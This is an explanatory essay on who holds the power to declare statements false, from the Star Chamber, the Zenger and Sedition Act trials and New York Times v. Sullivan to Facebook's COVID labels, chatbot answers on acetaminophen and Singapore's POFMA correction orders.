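# Who gains power when AI developers or governments decide what counts as false

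## What it means to have the power to declare a statement false

A labelling authority is a person or body whose decision that a statement is false has consequences for other people. English courts once held this power over critics of the Crown. Ministers hold it today in countries with false-news laws, which let the state correct, block or punish statements because they are false. Social media companies have used it on their users' posts, and AI developers hold a version of it because they influence which statements their systems repeat or contradict. People who debate this power disagree about who should decide, on what evidence, and what a speaker can do about a wrong decision, but hardly any of them deny that some statements are false.

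### One statement before four authorities

One example is the statement that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy causes autism. Acetaminophen, called paracetamol in Europe, is the active ingredient in Tylenol. It is one of the few drugs doctors recommend to pregnant women for pain and fever, and untreated fever can harm both the woman and the fetus, so wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the statement could cause harm. Czopek (2025) reported in *Research doesn’t show using Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism*, an article for the American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, that some studies have found more autism symptoms or diagnoses among exposed children and others have found no association.

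An official's verdict on the statement changes what the state requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence periodically since 2014, and each time it has said that weak studies and conflicting results kept it from determining causality, according to the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.; Phippen v. Walgreen Co* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on Tylenol. The judges wrote that the FDA requires a general pregnancy warning on the packet but none about autism. But in September 2025, President Trump publicly linked Tylenol to autism. A coalition of more than 250 autism researchers responded that the data did not support him, according to Science News' *With little proof, Trump links Tylenol to autism and touts a treatment*. In a poll after his statement, 4% of American adults called the causal claim "definitely true", 35% called it "definitely false",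 and most were unsure, according to AONL's *Poll* (2025).

In court, the statement that acetaminophen causes autism decides whether families can win damages. Hundreds of families sued the drug's makers and sellers for failing to warn them. The trial judge, Denise Cote, excluded the families' experts on causation and, with no expert left, gave judgment for the companies. She did not declare the statement false, but her ruling kept it from a jury. In July 2026 the Second Circuit held that she had gone too far in excluding three of the experts, and revived the cases. The judges stressed that they were deciding only how closely a trial judge may scrutinise a qualified expert's conclusions, not whether acetaminophen causes autism. They also noted that numerous relevant studies had appeared since her decision, according to JURIST's *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases* (2026).

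A platform's verdict changes how many people see a statement. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) describes how Facebook handled posts about COVID-19 that outside fact-checkers had rated false. The company showed these posts to fewer people and covered them with a warning, and 95% of the time people who saw the warning did not go on to view the post. Software then searched for copies, and in March 2020 about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, or about 10,000 posts per article.

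A chatbot may not visibly label a claim as false. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The developer influences what the model states as true through further training and standing instructions. When asked about acetaminophen in pregnancy, ChatGPT answered that no study had proved harm from normal use, according to Healio's *AI provides evidence-based information about acetaminophen use during pregnancy*. That is close to the FDA's position. Chatbots have not always done so well. In February 2025, researchers asked five of them health questions worded to push them towards misinformation and judged half the answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Either way, the user reads one answer and may never learn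 that anyone disputes it.

### The parts of a labelling authority

Every authority that labels statements false can be described by its definition of falsehood, its way of choosing cases, who decides them, the burden of proof, the consequence of a label and the means of appeal, though any one of these may be absent.

Definitions of "false" vary. In February 2021, Facebook began removing a longer list of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. It counted a claim as false if public health experts had debunked it, so in practice it borrowed its definition from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Judge Cote's test was whether an expert's methods were reliable, not whether the conclusion was true.

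The power to choose which cases to take up is easier to overlook. A court has to wait until somebody sues, but a minister, a platform or a fact-checker can look for statements to judge. An authority that picks its own cases can correct one party's falsehoods and ignore the same kind from the other party, even if every verdict is right. Proving that a label was accurate doesn't answer the objection that labels were applied selectively. It also matters whether the decider has a stake in the outcome. A judge ruling on a claim about Tylenol has none, but a minister who orders corrections, as ministers can in Singapore, may be ruling on a statement about the government.

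The burden of proof determines which side loses when nobody can show whether a statement is true or false. It decides the outcome for the Tylenol statement because the evidence is inconclusive. If the speaker has to prove that the drug causes autism, the speaker loses, but if the authority has to prove that it does not, the authority loses on the same studies.

The consequences of having a statement declared false range from a critical article to reduced circulation, removal and prison. Facebook warned in 2021 that it might remove whole accounts and groups that kept sharing the listed claims. The families in the Tylenol cases could appeal to three judges above the one who ruled against them, while Facebook's users could appeal to the company itself. For fifteen weeks, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was man-made as false and removed it. It stopped doing so on 26 May 2021, citing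 ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus.

### Fact and opinion

A statement of fact is one that evidence could show to be true or false, while an opinion is a judgement on which people with the same evidence can differ. Authorities that claim power only over false statements of fact rely on this distinction. It is clear enough much of the time, but it is hard to apply to inferences from facts.

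In April 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the *Guardian* that the British Chiropractic Association claimed its members could help treat children with colic, ear infections and asthma "even though there is not a jot of evidence". The association turned down the newspaper's offer of space to reply and sued Singh alone for libel. The trial judge held that whether evidence existed was a verifiable fact. Under English law Singh would then have had to prove his statement true or lose the case.

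The Court of Appeal reversed this in *British Chiropractic Association v Singh* (2010). The association relied partly on a 1989 study of 316 children, whose crying fell from 5.2 hours a day to 0.65 within two weeks. The study had no control group, and babies often grow out of colic anyway. Two people can accept those figures and still disagree about whether they are evidence that chiropractic works. The judges reasoned that such information is evidence to a literalist but may be worthless to someone who wants a dependable generalisation about cause and effect. They read Singh's "not a jot of evidence" as "no worthwhile evidence", called it a value judgement, and warned that making him prove it would turn the court into "an Orwellian ministry of truth". By then the case had run for nearly two years, and they thought it had almost certainly discouraged others from repeating his criticism.

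Not all inferences are opinions. That smoking causes lung cancer is also an inference, drawn largely from observational studies, in which researchers compare exposed and unexposed people without assigning the exposure. The Second Circuit quoted a standard reference manual for judges, which says that epidemiology cannot deductively prove causation but can justify a very strong inference. So the statements about smoking and Tylenol have the same logical form but differ in how strongly the evidence supports them. In 2021 thirteen authors and seventy-eight other signatories urged pregnant women to use acetaminophen cautiously, without concluding that it causes autism or attention disorders. Other scientists replied that even this advice could push women towards less safe drugs. Somebody has to decide how strong the support must be before the statement, or its denial, counts as fact. In Singh's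 case, the classification as fact or opinion also determined the burden of proof, and the trial judge's classification would probably have decided the trial.

### The case for an authority, and Mill's case against

The argument for having labelling authorities is that false claims can cause harm. A 2019 study of more than 657,000 children found no evidence that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism, as Basilio noted in *Scientific American*. Yet in April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines*. Fewer than 5% thought this definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorsed false claims were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines for their children as parents who rejected them.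 This is a correlation in a poll, and some of those parents may have distrusted vaccines first. Still, few parents can check a study of 657,000 children for themselves, and their children bear the harm if they get it wrong. If parents listen when a trusted body says the claim is false, some of that harm can be avoided.

The best-known argument on the other side is John Stuart Mill's in *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". For Mill, people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the opposing case, not when they merely feel sure. The suppressed opinion may be true, and suppressing it removes the means of finding out. Mill thought the court that condemned Socrates honestly believed him guilty.

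Mill then raised an objection to his own argument. Governments act on fallible beliefs all the time. They have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. They must form the truest opinions they can and act on them, and according to the objection, suppressing dangerous falsehoods should be no different.

Mill answered that it assumes "very much more". He argued that we can be confident in an opinion when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to, but that treating it as true in order to prevent refutation destroys the ground for that confidence. Human judgement deserves trust, in his view, only because people can correct their errors, which they can do only while others remain free to point them out. He also rejected the fallback that some beliefs are too useful to be open to attack, since the usefulness of a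 belief is as disputable as its truth.

Under this distinction, a health agency may recommend a vaccine, pay for it and publish its reasons, so long as it leaves critics free to speak. Mill's answer deals less well with harm that beliefs cause while the discussion is still going on, such as a measles outbreak that spreads before the better argument wins. But a recent case illustrates his warning about those who decide what is false. Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that the agency then changed this to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". If Congress had made it an offence in 2021 to contradict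 the CDC on vaccines, the law would have protected the 657,000-child study for four years and then exposed doctors who cite it to prosecution.

### Uscinski and Butler on fact-checkers

Journalists who publish fact-checks seem to be the kind of authority Mill had least reason to fear, because a statement they rate false can still circulate. But *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) sharply criticizes how they choose and judge claims. If claims are not selected systematically, a politician's collected ratings can make him look more or less honest than he is. Fact-checkers also combine several claims under one rating, rate predictions before the events happen, and rule on contested claims about causes. Uscinski and Butler attribute these practices to the assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which leaves fact-checkers unable to see a politician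 who disagrees as anything but a liar.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had a selection problem of their own, because they had drawn their examples from several outlets, some of which did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen added that fact-checking is meant to inform people about particular claims, not to rank politicians by honesty, and pointed to agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias would produce agreement just as easily.

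Some of this can be measured. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks from 2007 to 2019. They found no concentration on one party and no accusations of lying without evidence of intent, which weakens the harsher parts of the critique. But 279 of the checks (33%) gave a single rating to several claims. Senator Amy Klobuchar, for example, had said that millions of Americans need mental healthcare, that Iowa has only 64 public beds for it, and that other states are similar. PolitiFact rated the whole statement "Mostly True", although the first claim was plainly true and the last looked wrong, since Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people against 11.7 nationally. Another 92 checks (11%) rated statements that the two researchers considered uncheckable, such as predictions. The researchers' own agreement on what was checkable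 scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so even deciding which statements can be fact-checked takes some judgement.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier results conflict on whether fact-checkers agree with one another. Amazeen found consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US elections. In a 2018 comparison, Chloe Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods but less on ambiguous statements. The rating a politician gets for an ambiguous statement can therefore depend on which fact-checker reviews it.

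## Seditious libel: who judged truth in England and America

English officials could once prosecute their critics for seditious libel. This was the crime of publishing criticism that lowered the government or its officers in public esteem, even if the criticism was true. Lawyers and printers spent much of the eighteenth century trying to have juries decide whether a publication was libellous, and some also tried to make truth a defence. In 1798 the United States Congress included both reforms in the Sedition Act, which the governing party then used against its critics.

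### What the Star Chamber punished

The Star Chamber was a court of royal councillors and senior judges that sat without a jury. In 1605 it dealt with a man who had confessed to writing a verse libel on two Archbishops of Canterbury, one of them dead. Edward Coke prosecuted him as attorney general and then wrote *The Case de Libellis Famosis* (1605), the account that later judges treated as the law.

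Coke based his rules on public order. A libel on a private man might provoke his family and friends to take revenge, so it threatened the peace whether or not it was true. A libel on a magistrate did the same and also discredited the king who had appointed him. Coke asked what greater scandal of government there could be than "corrupt or wicked Magistrates", but he took this as a reason to punish the accuser more severely, not to find out whether the magistrate was corrupt. The target's death made no difference, because the libel also slandered the state, which does not die.

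He gave two reasons for holding it "not material" whether a libel was true. First, in a settled state, a person with a grievance ought to take it to the courts instead of taking revenge in writing. Second, he compared libel to poison. A man attacked with a sword can see his enemy and defend himself, but a poisoner works in secret, as does an anonymous libeller who damages someone's reputation. Neither reason depends on the libel being false. Going to court was also less useful to someone accusing an official, because the king appointed the judges and could dismiss them.

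William Hudson, a barrister who wrote the standard treatise on the Star Chamber, thought a true libel more likely than a false one to cause a breach of the peace. He wrote that "it is not the matter but the manner which is punishable". Egan, who quotes him, notes that truth had been a defence in the common law courts, so the Star Chamber took away a protection that speakers had. The penalties were fines, prison and, in extreme cases, the pillory and loss of the ears. Someone who found a libel on a private man could burn it, but had to take a libel on an official straight to a magistrate, who would try to trace the author.

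Under these rules the court decided only whether a text was discreditable, so truth was no defence. The boundaries of the offence were also vague. Rushton, in *The Rise and Fall of Seditious Words, 1650 to 1750*, studied spoken insults in the local courts of northern England, where magistrates classed only a few as seditious and did so inconsistently. In 1664 a man said that a justice of the peace looked more like a horse rider than a justice, and the court treated this as a mere insult. But a few years earlier, a farmer who called the justices tyrants was found guilty of sedition. Such prosecutions became rarer after 1700, except during the panics over the Jacobite risings, which aimed to restore the exiled Stuart kings.

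### The quarrel over the jury

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but its rules on libel survived. Chief Justice John Holt brought them into the ordinary courts after the Revolution of 1688, and Lord Mansfield, a later chief justice, revised them, according to *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech*. The ordinary courts had juries, and judges could no longer punish jurors for their verdicts. That protection dated from 1670, when a court freed Edward Bushell, a juror whom the Old Bailey judges had jailed for acquitting the Quakers William Penn and William Mead "against full and manifest evidence". The judges who released him said they could not tell from the record whether the evidence had been manifest or doubtful, according to *Records of Judicial Cases (1670-88)*.

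Judges could not control the verdict in libel cases, but they could limit what the jury decided. They told jurors to decide only whether the accused had published the words, and whether the words referred to the people and events that the prosecutor said they did. The judges decided for themselves whether the words were libellous, on the ground that the meaning of a document is a matter of law. They also presumed criminal intent from the act of publishing. Under these instructions, a juror who thought a pamphlet accurate and harmless still had to convict a bookseller once a witness swore to having bought it in the shop.

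The best-known challenge came from colonial New York. John Peter Zenger printed a newspaper that accused the governor, William Cosby, of abusing his office. Grand juries declined to indict him, so the attorney general charged him by information, a written accusation that needs no grand jury. At the trial in August 1735, Zenger's lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, admitted publication, which should have been enough to convict him. But Hamilton argued that the prosecutor had to prove the articles false, because the charge called them false. When the prosecutor would not, Hamilton offered to prove them true. Chief Justice James DeLancey, whom Cosby had appointed, refused to hear the evidence because a true statement could still be libel. Hamilton then told the jurors, New Yorkers who knew how the governor behaved, that they had the right to decide the whole case. They soon acquitted Zenger.

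The verdict did not change the law, because a jury's decision does not bind later courts and DeLancey's ruling on truth stood. But it showed that a jury could defeat a prosecution if it was willing to ignore the judge. English judges still held to the narrow question half a century later. In 1783 William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph in Wales, had a pamphlet reprinted in which a gentleman persuades a farmer that Parliament should be reformed. In 1784 a jury at Shrewsbury found him "guilty of publishing only". The judge, Francis Buller, objected to the word "only". After Buller argued with the defence lawyer, Thomas Erskine, the jurors agreed to say that Shipley had published the pamphlet and that they had not decided whether it was a libel.

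Erskine asked for a new trial. He argued that guilt depends on intention, that intention is a fact, and that a jury barred from considering it has not tried the accused. Mansfield refused. He reasoned that if jurors decided what counted as a libel, the law would depend on what twelve men happened to think that day, and no printer could know it in advance. He added that judges were by then independent of ministers and the king. Mansfield had a point about predictability, but the judges' own test, whether a text tended to discredit the government, was no easier for a printer to apply. The judges then released the dean because the charge did not properly set out a crime, which left the rule in place.

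Parliament overturned this limit on juries in 1792 by passing Fox's Libel Act, introduced by Charles James Fox, the leading opposition politician. The Act let jurors give a verdict on the whole matter and forbade judges to direct a conviction merely because the prosecutor had proved publication and meaning. Judges could still give the jury their opinion. Lubasz, in *Public Opinion Comes of Age*, describes the Act as the end of sixty years of cases on the question. The Act did not make truth a defence. Parliament did so in 1843 for true statements published for the public benefit, but that change covered libels on individuals, not sedition.

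Prosecutions did not fall after 1792. The government, alarmed by the French Revolution, tried Thomas Paine in his absence on 18 December 1792 for the second part of *Rights of Man*. *Trial of Thomas Paine, for a Libel* lists a special jury, drawn from wealthier men, with a merchant as foreman. The jurors convicted Paine without waiting for the attorney general's reply to the defence. A year later a jury tried James Perry, editor of the *Morning Chronicle*, for printing a reform society's address. The jurors first found him guilty of publishing but without malicious intent. When Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, refused to accept that verdict, they acquitted him.

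So the Act protected a writer only when the jurors were willing to side with him. The government prosecuted the satirist William Hone by information, which avoided a grand jury, and tried him before special juries on three successive days in December 1817, according to the title page of *The Three Trials of William Hone*. It formally accused him of mocking the liturgy in his political parodies. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, presided on the last two days and pressed for a conviction, but all three juries acquitted Hone. In 1831 the government charged the journalist William Cobbett with seditious libel after newspapers linked his lecture tour to the burning of farms in the same districts, according to Labour Affairs' *The 1831 Trial of William Cobbett*. The jury could not agree, and Cobbett went free. Ministers brought few such cases after that.

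### The Sedition Act of 1798

In 1798 the United States was close to war with France. The Federalists, the party of President John Adams, controlled Congress and saw Vice President Thomas Jefferson's Republicans (not the modern party of that name) as enemy sympathisers. The House of Representatives passed the Sedition Act by 44 votes to 41, and Adams signed it on 14 July.

The Sedition Act of 1798 was milder on paper than the English law. A conviction required a "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president, and an intention to defame them, to stir up hatred against them or to encourage resistance to the law. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a fine of $2,000. The accused could offer the truth as a defence, and the jury could decide both law and fact "under the direction of the court". Ragsdale (2005), in *The Sedition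 Act Trials*, a history for the Federal Judicial Center, notes that some American states had already adopted these reforms and that Adams had supported them.

Two Republican congressmen explained in advance why the safeguards would fail. Albert Gallatin of Pennsylvania said that political writing nearly always mixes facts with opinions, and asked, "how could the truth of opinions be proven by evidence?" He imagined a man prosecuted for writing that the Sedition Act itself served party purposes, and a jury of the administration's friends calling that opinion groundless and therefore false. John Nicholas of Virginia objected that the president appointed both the judges and the marshals who summoned the jurors, so the people trying the case would in effect be parties to it. He added that printers would suppress even true statements, because a man may know that something is true and still be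 unable to prove it in court.

### Matthew Lyon and "ridiculous pomp"

Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont running for re-election, was among the first people tried. The main charge concerned a letter he wrote before the Act passed, which a newspaper printed afterwards. In it, he said that whenever he saw the executive swallow up the public welfare "in an unbounded thirst for ridiculous pomp, foolish adulation, and selfish avarice", he would not be its "humble advocate".

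Read literally, the sentence describes what Lyon would do if he saw such things, so it contains no claim about Adams that could be false. The prosecutors dealt with this by adding their own interpretations. DocsTeach's *Indictment, US v. Matthew Lyon* follows the words "the executive" with "meaning the said John Adams President of the United States".

Lyon, who had no legal training, defended himself in October 1798 and tried to prove that the statement was true. His only witness was the presiding judge, Justice William Paterson of the Supreme Court. Lyon asked whether Paterson had dined with the president and seen his ridiculous pomp and parade. Paterson answered that he had occasionally done so and had seen "a great deal of plainness and simplicity". Lyon asked whether he had seen more pomp and servants there than at the tavern in Rutland, where the trial was held, and Paterson did not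 reply. The *Aurora*, a Republican newspaper, claimed that Paterson smoked a cigar instead, according to VTDigger's *Then Again Vermont congressman targeted for sedition* (2022).

The exchange was partly a joke, but it shows why Lyon's defense was difficult. He would lose unless he proved that what he wrote was true, and although a witness could have counted the president's servants, no count could prove that the number was ridiculous.

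Paterson's instructions weakened the defence further. In the Vermont circuit court's *Lyon's Case*, he told the jury that the only questions were whether Lyon had published the writing and whether he had done so seditiously. Jurors were to ask whether such language could have had any purpose other than to make the president and government "odious or contemptible". Paterson required them to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but he did not ask them to decide whether the words were false, although the Act made falsity part of the crime. The jury convicted Lyon after about an hour, and Paterson sentenced him to four months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

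Vermont's voters re-elected Lyon while he was in jail. In 1799 the district attorney charged him again, partly for bringing the courts into disrepute with his account of the trial, although the House had deliberately removed the courts from the list of institutions that the Act protected.

### Thomas Cooper and proof "to the marrow"

In April 1800 Thomas Cooper, a trained lawyer, made a more serious attempt to prove that his claims were true. He had published a handbill criticising President Adams over military spending, government borrowing and the surrender of a sailor to the British. Adams had personally told the secretary of state, Timothy Pickering, that Cooper's writings deserved prosecution. Cooper gave the court a list of twelve facts he meant to prove and asked it to summon Adams as a witness. Justice Samuel Chase, who presided, refused, and the State Department said it had none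 of the documents Cooper wanted. The officials Cooper had criticised held much of the evidence he needed, so he had to rely on the public papers he could find.

Chase then went through Cooper's statements for the jury. Cooper had complained that the government was borrowing at 8% "in time of peace". Chase replied that France had seized American ships and that the United States had armed its own ships and captured French ones. He admitted that nobody had declared war, but he called the phrase an untruth that Cooper had knowingly published.

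Cooper had also written that the country was threatened with a standing, or permanent, army. Chase answered that the Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, so a standing army could not exist in America until someone destroyed the Constitution. On that definition, no accusation that a president wanted a standing army could ever be true. Chase also treated Cooper as having said that the army already existed, though Cooper had written only of a threat.

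The disagreement over the sailor Jonathan Robbins was about law. Cooper accused Adams of interfering with a court to hand over Robbins, whom Cooper called an American forced into the British navy. Chase did not dispute that Adams had directed the surrender, but said that a treaty obliged the president to give up a man accused of murder on a British warship, and that carrying out the treaty could not be interference. Historians can still argue either side of that legal question.

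Chase told the jurors to acquit if Cooper had proved his facts, but he required proof of every charge "to the marrow", so proving two of three assertions was not enough. Even if Cooper showed that Adams had wrongly interfered with the court, he would still have to prove that Robbins was born in America and that the British had forced him to serve. The prosecutor had to prove publication and bad intent. Chase found evidence of bad intent in the handbill's promise that people would learn about Robbins before the election, although influencing voters is the usual purpose of political criticism.

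The jury convicted Cooper in less than an hour, and he received six months in prison and a $400 fine. A note printed with the report of the case calls Chase's conduct moderate compared with his treatment of the pamphleteer James Callender a few weeks later. Callender's indictment cited twenty passages from one pamphlet, and Chase again required any evidence of truth to answer the whole charge. He rejected the questions the defence lawyers proposed for their main witness, and the lawyers walked out. Today American courts would treat the disputes between Cooper and Chase as matters of opinion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thomas Cooper & Elizabeth Ryland Priestley, Guest-Blogging*.

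### Whom the government prosecuted

The historian James Morton Smith's 1956 count of fourteen indictments under the Act, plus three under the older common law, was the usual figure. Ragsdale counts at least twenty-six people. Bird (2016), in *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798*, went back to the court files and Pickering's handwritten papers and found many more. According to Schafer in *First Amendment News 277*, Bird's later book raises the total to 51 prosecutions and 126 defendants.

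Many of the defendants added in the larger total were Pennsylvanians who had resisted a federal property tax. Prosecutors charged them under the Act's section on conspiracies against the law, which applied whether or not anyone had said something false. In the speech cases, Ragsdale reports that all the people he counts were political opponents of the Adams administration. They included the editor of the leading opposition newspaper and Luther Baldwin, who made a drunken joke outside a New Jersey tavern about a cannon salute and the president's backside. A court fined Baldwin and his companion a total of $200, Law Gazette's *Criminal Dissent* reports. Defendants occasionally won. Bird found court papers recording the 1800 acquittal of Samuel Shaw, a Vermont man.

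The wording of the Act made selective use easy. It protected the president and Congress, which the Federalists held, but not the vice president, Thomas Jefferson. The New York Review of Books points out that Federalist newspapers could therefore say what they liked about him. The Act was also due to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next inauguration, so a new president could never use it against the people who wrote it.

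Jefferson won the election, and the number of Republican newspapers had grown sharply while the Act was in force. Yet his party soon used the same power. According to Ragsdale, Jefferson suggested that a few selected prosecutions in state courts would help restrain the Federalist press. In 1806 a federal judge he had appointed encouraged a grand jury to indict two Connecticut printers over a report that Jefferson and Congress had secretly bribed Napoleon. The Supreme Court ended such federal prosecutions in 1812, when it held that federal courts could not try crimes that existed only at common law.

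### Why American law protects some false statements

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the Sedition Act was constitutional while it was in force, but it discussed the question in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King bought a page in the *New York Times* to describe how officials in the South were treating civil rights protesters. Some details were wrong. The advertisement said King had been arrested seven times, when he had been arrested four times, and that police in Montgomery, Alabama, had surrounded a college campus, when they had only gathered near it. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him.

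Alabama law presumed that the statements were false and malicious, and a defendant who pleaded truth had to prove them true in all their particulars. Chase had demanded much the same of Cooper. The jury awarded Sullivan $500,000, 250 times the largest fine the Sedition Act had allowed for a libel.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Justice William Brennan wrote that a public official cannot win damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the test has nothing to do with spite. The official must prove actual malice with convincing clarity, a higher standard than is usual in a civil case. A newspaper is therefore not liable for an honest mistake, even if it harms the official's reputation.

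Brennan argued that people who debate freely will inevitably get some things wrong, and that speakers who must guarantee every fact will also hold back true statements, for fear that they cannot prove them or afford the trial. He did not claim that false statements are valuable in themselves. Nicholas had predicted this self-censorship in 1798, and courts in other countries have since used similar reasoning against false-news laws. Brennan also discussed the Sedition Act at length and found a broad consensus that it had violated the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

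Justice Byron White, who had joined the decision that set the actual malice rule, complained in 1985 that an official who cannot prove actual malice gets no ruling on the facts, even when everyone accepts that the statement was false. Justice Hugo Black had objected in 1964 that the rule protected too little, because a hostile jury could too easily find malice. He would have protected all criticism of officials' public conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas has more recently urged courts to apply the First Amendment as the people who ratified it understood it, which could leave libel law much closer to the old English rules. Schafer replies that Bird's research undercuts the history behind this view, because printers and politicians of the 1790s had no single, narrow idea of press freedom, and some had rejected seditious libel well before they faced prosecution for it.

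England kept the offence much longer but almost stopped using it. In 1947 a jury quickly acquitted James Caunt, a Lancashire newspaper editor who had published a violently antisemitic article, after the judge told jurors that the prosecution had to prove Caunt intended to stir up violence. Parliament abolished sedition and seditious libel in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Claire Ward, the justice minister responsible, said one reason was that other countries had cited the English offences to justify keeping similar laws and using them to restrict the press.

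## Singapore: ministers who order corrections

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) lets any minister order people to publish a notice that something they put online is false. This order, called a correction direction, is much milder than a prosecution for seditious libel, because the original statement stays up and the order carries no punishment for having made it. But the minister who orders the correction is often the one whose work the statement criticised, and a court examines the order only if the recipient brings a case.

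K. Shanmugam, the law minister, raised the idea of a fake news law in 2017, and ten members of parliament held eight days of hearings on it the next year. In *Five years of Pofma*, a review for the *Straits Times*, Goh (2024) recalls that witnesses doubted whether anyone could define an online falsehood and worried about free speech. Parliament passed the Act in May 2019, and it took effect on 2 October.

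### What a minister has to decide

The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) sets two conditions for an order. A false statement of fact must have reached at least one internet user in Singapore, and the minister must be "of the opinion" that an order is in the public interest. A statement of fact is anything a reasonable person would take to be a representation of fact. It counts as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context, so a minister can act against an accurate sentence that leaves a wrong impression. Someone who had every reason to believe the statement can still receive an order.

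The public interest covers national security, public health and finances, relations with other countries, elections, and preventing hatred between groups. It also covers whatever is necessary or expedient to prevent "a diminution of public confidence" in the government or another public body. Coke gave a similar reason for punishing libels on magistrates, whether true or false.

Ministers do not have to explain how an order serves the public interest, according to *Dictating the Internet* (2021), a briefing by the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group of judges and lawyers. In April 2020 the finance minister ordered corrections to posts about the salary of Ho Ching, the prime minister's wife and head of the state investment company Temasek. When the opposition Workers' Party questioned the purpose of these orders in Parliament, a minister replied that this was for the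 High Court to decide, because a news site had already asked the court to review them.

The minister "within whose domain the falsehood falls" decides whether to correct it by weighing its nature, its context and the harm to the public, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2024). In practice, the health minister judges claims about health policy and the home affairs minister judges claims about prisons. These ministers have the staff who know the facts, but they also have the most to lose if the claim is true.

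### One order, from the notice to the appeal

The opposition Singapore Democratic Party (SDP) brought the first challenge to reach the High Court. In June 2019 it published an article that argued for hiring Singaporeans first and mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, and "retrenched" means laid off. After the Act took effect, the party linked to the article in two Facebook posts and paid to promote one of them, which had a chart of falling local and rising foreign employment.

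On 14 December 2019 the Minister for Manpower issued three correction directions, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021). She identified as false the statements that layoffs of local PMETs had been increasing and that local PMET employment had gone down. The party had until 4 p.m. the next day to put a notice at the top of the article and both posts. Each notice had to state that the post contained a falsehood and that "there is no rising trend of local PMET retrenchment", and to link to a government page with "the correct facts".

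The party complied. If it had refused, a court could have fined it up to S$500,000. An individual who ignores a correction direction "without reasonable excuse" faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The minister can also have internet providers block the website. Recipients pay the cost of complying. They must comply even while they challenge the order, because it stays in force and a pending appeal is no defence to a charge of ignoring it.

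The Act requires a recipient to apply to the minister who gave the order before going to court. The *Application Form* (2019) from the POFMA Office, the government unit that administers the Act, has a blank for that minister's name. The SDP applied on 3 January 2020, and the minister refused three days later. The party filed its case in the High Court on 8 January and lost on 5 February. The notices were still in force when it fought the general election of July 2020. The Court of Appeal ruled on 8 October 2021, nearly 22 months after the original order.

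The High Court can cancel a correction direction on appeal only if the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. A recipient cannot win by showing that the minister misjudged the public interest or ignored the same falsehood when somebody else published it.

### Who must prove that a statement is false

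Two High Court judges disagreed about the burden of proof. In the SDP's case, Ang Cheng Hock held that the minister had to show that the correction direction should stand. He reasoned that the constitution starts from free speech, so whoever restricts it must justify doing so. He also noted that the court was to hear the matter afresh, and that a minister usually has far better access to the facts than a speaker. A few weeks later, Belinda Ang put the burden on the speaker in a case brought by The Online Citizen, an independent news site edited by Terry Xu.

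The Court of Appeal sided with Belinda Ang. The Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* summarizes the court's reasons. The law presumes that officials act lawfully until someone gives grounds to think otherwise. If the minister had to prove every case from the start, people could bring baseless challenges at no risk. The recipient is challenging a government decision, so it should be treated as a claimant.

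The burden shifts, however, once the recipient shows a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion, meaning enough to raise a real doubt about the correction direction. The minister must then answer with evidence, and the court decides which account is more probable. This is easier on speakers than Justice Chase's rule that Thomas Cooper prove every charge "to the marrow". The court also rejected the attorney general's argument that a statement counts as a falsehood, and so falls outside constitutional protection, before any court has ruled on it. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon called this argument "untenable", according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2021), and held that judges make the final decision.

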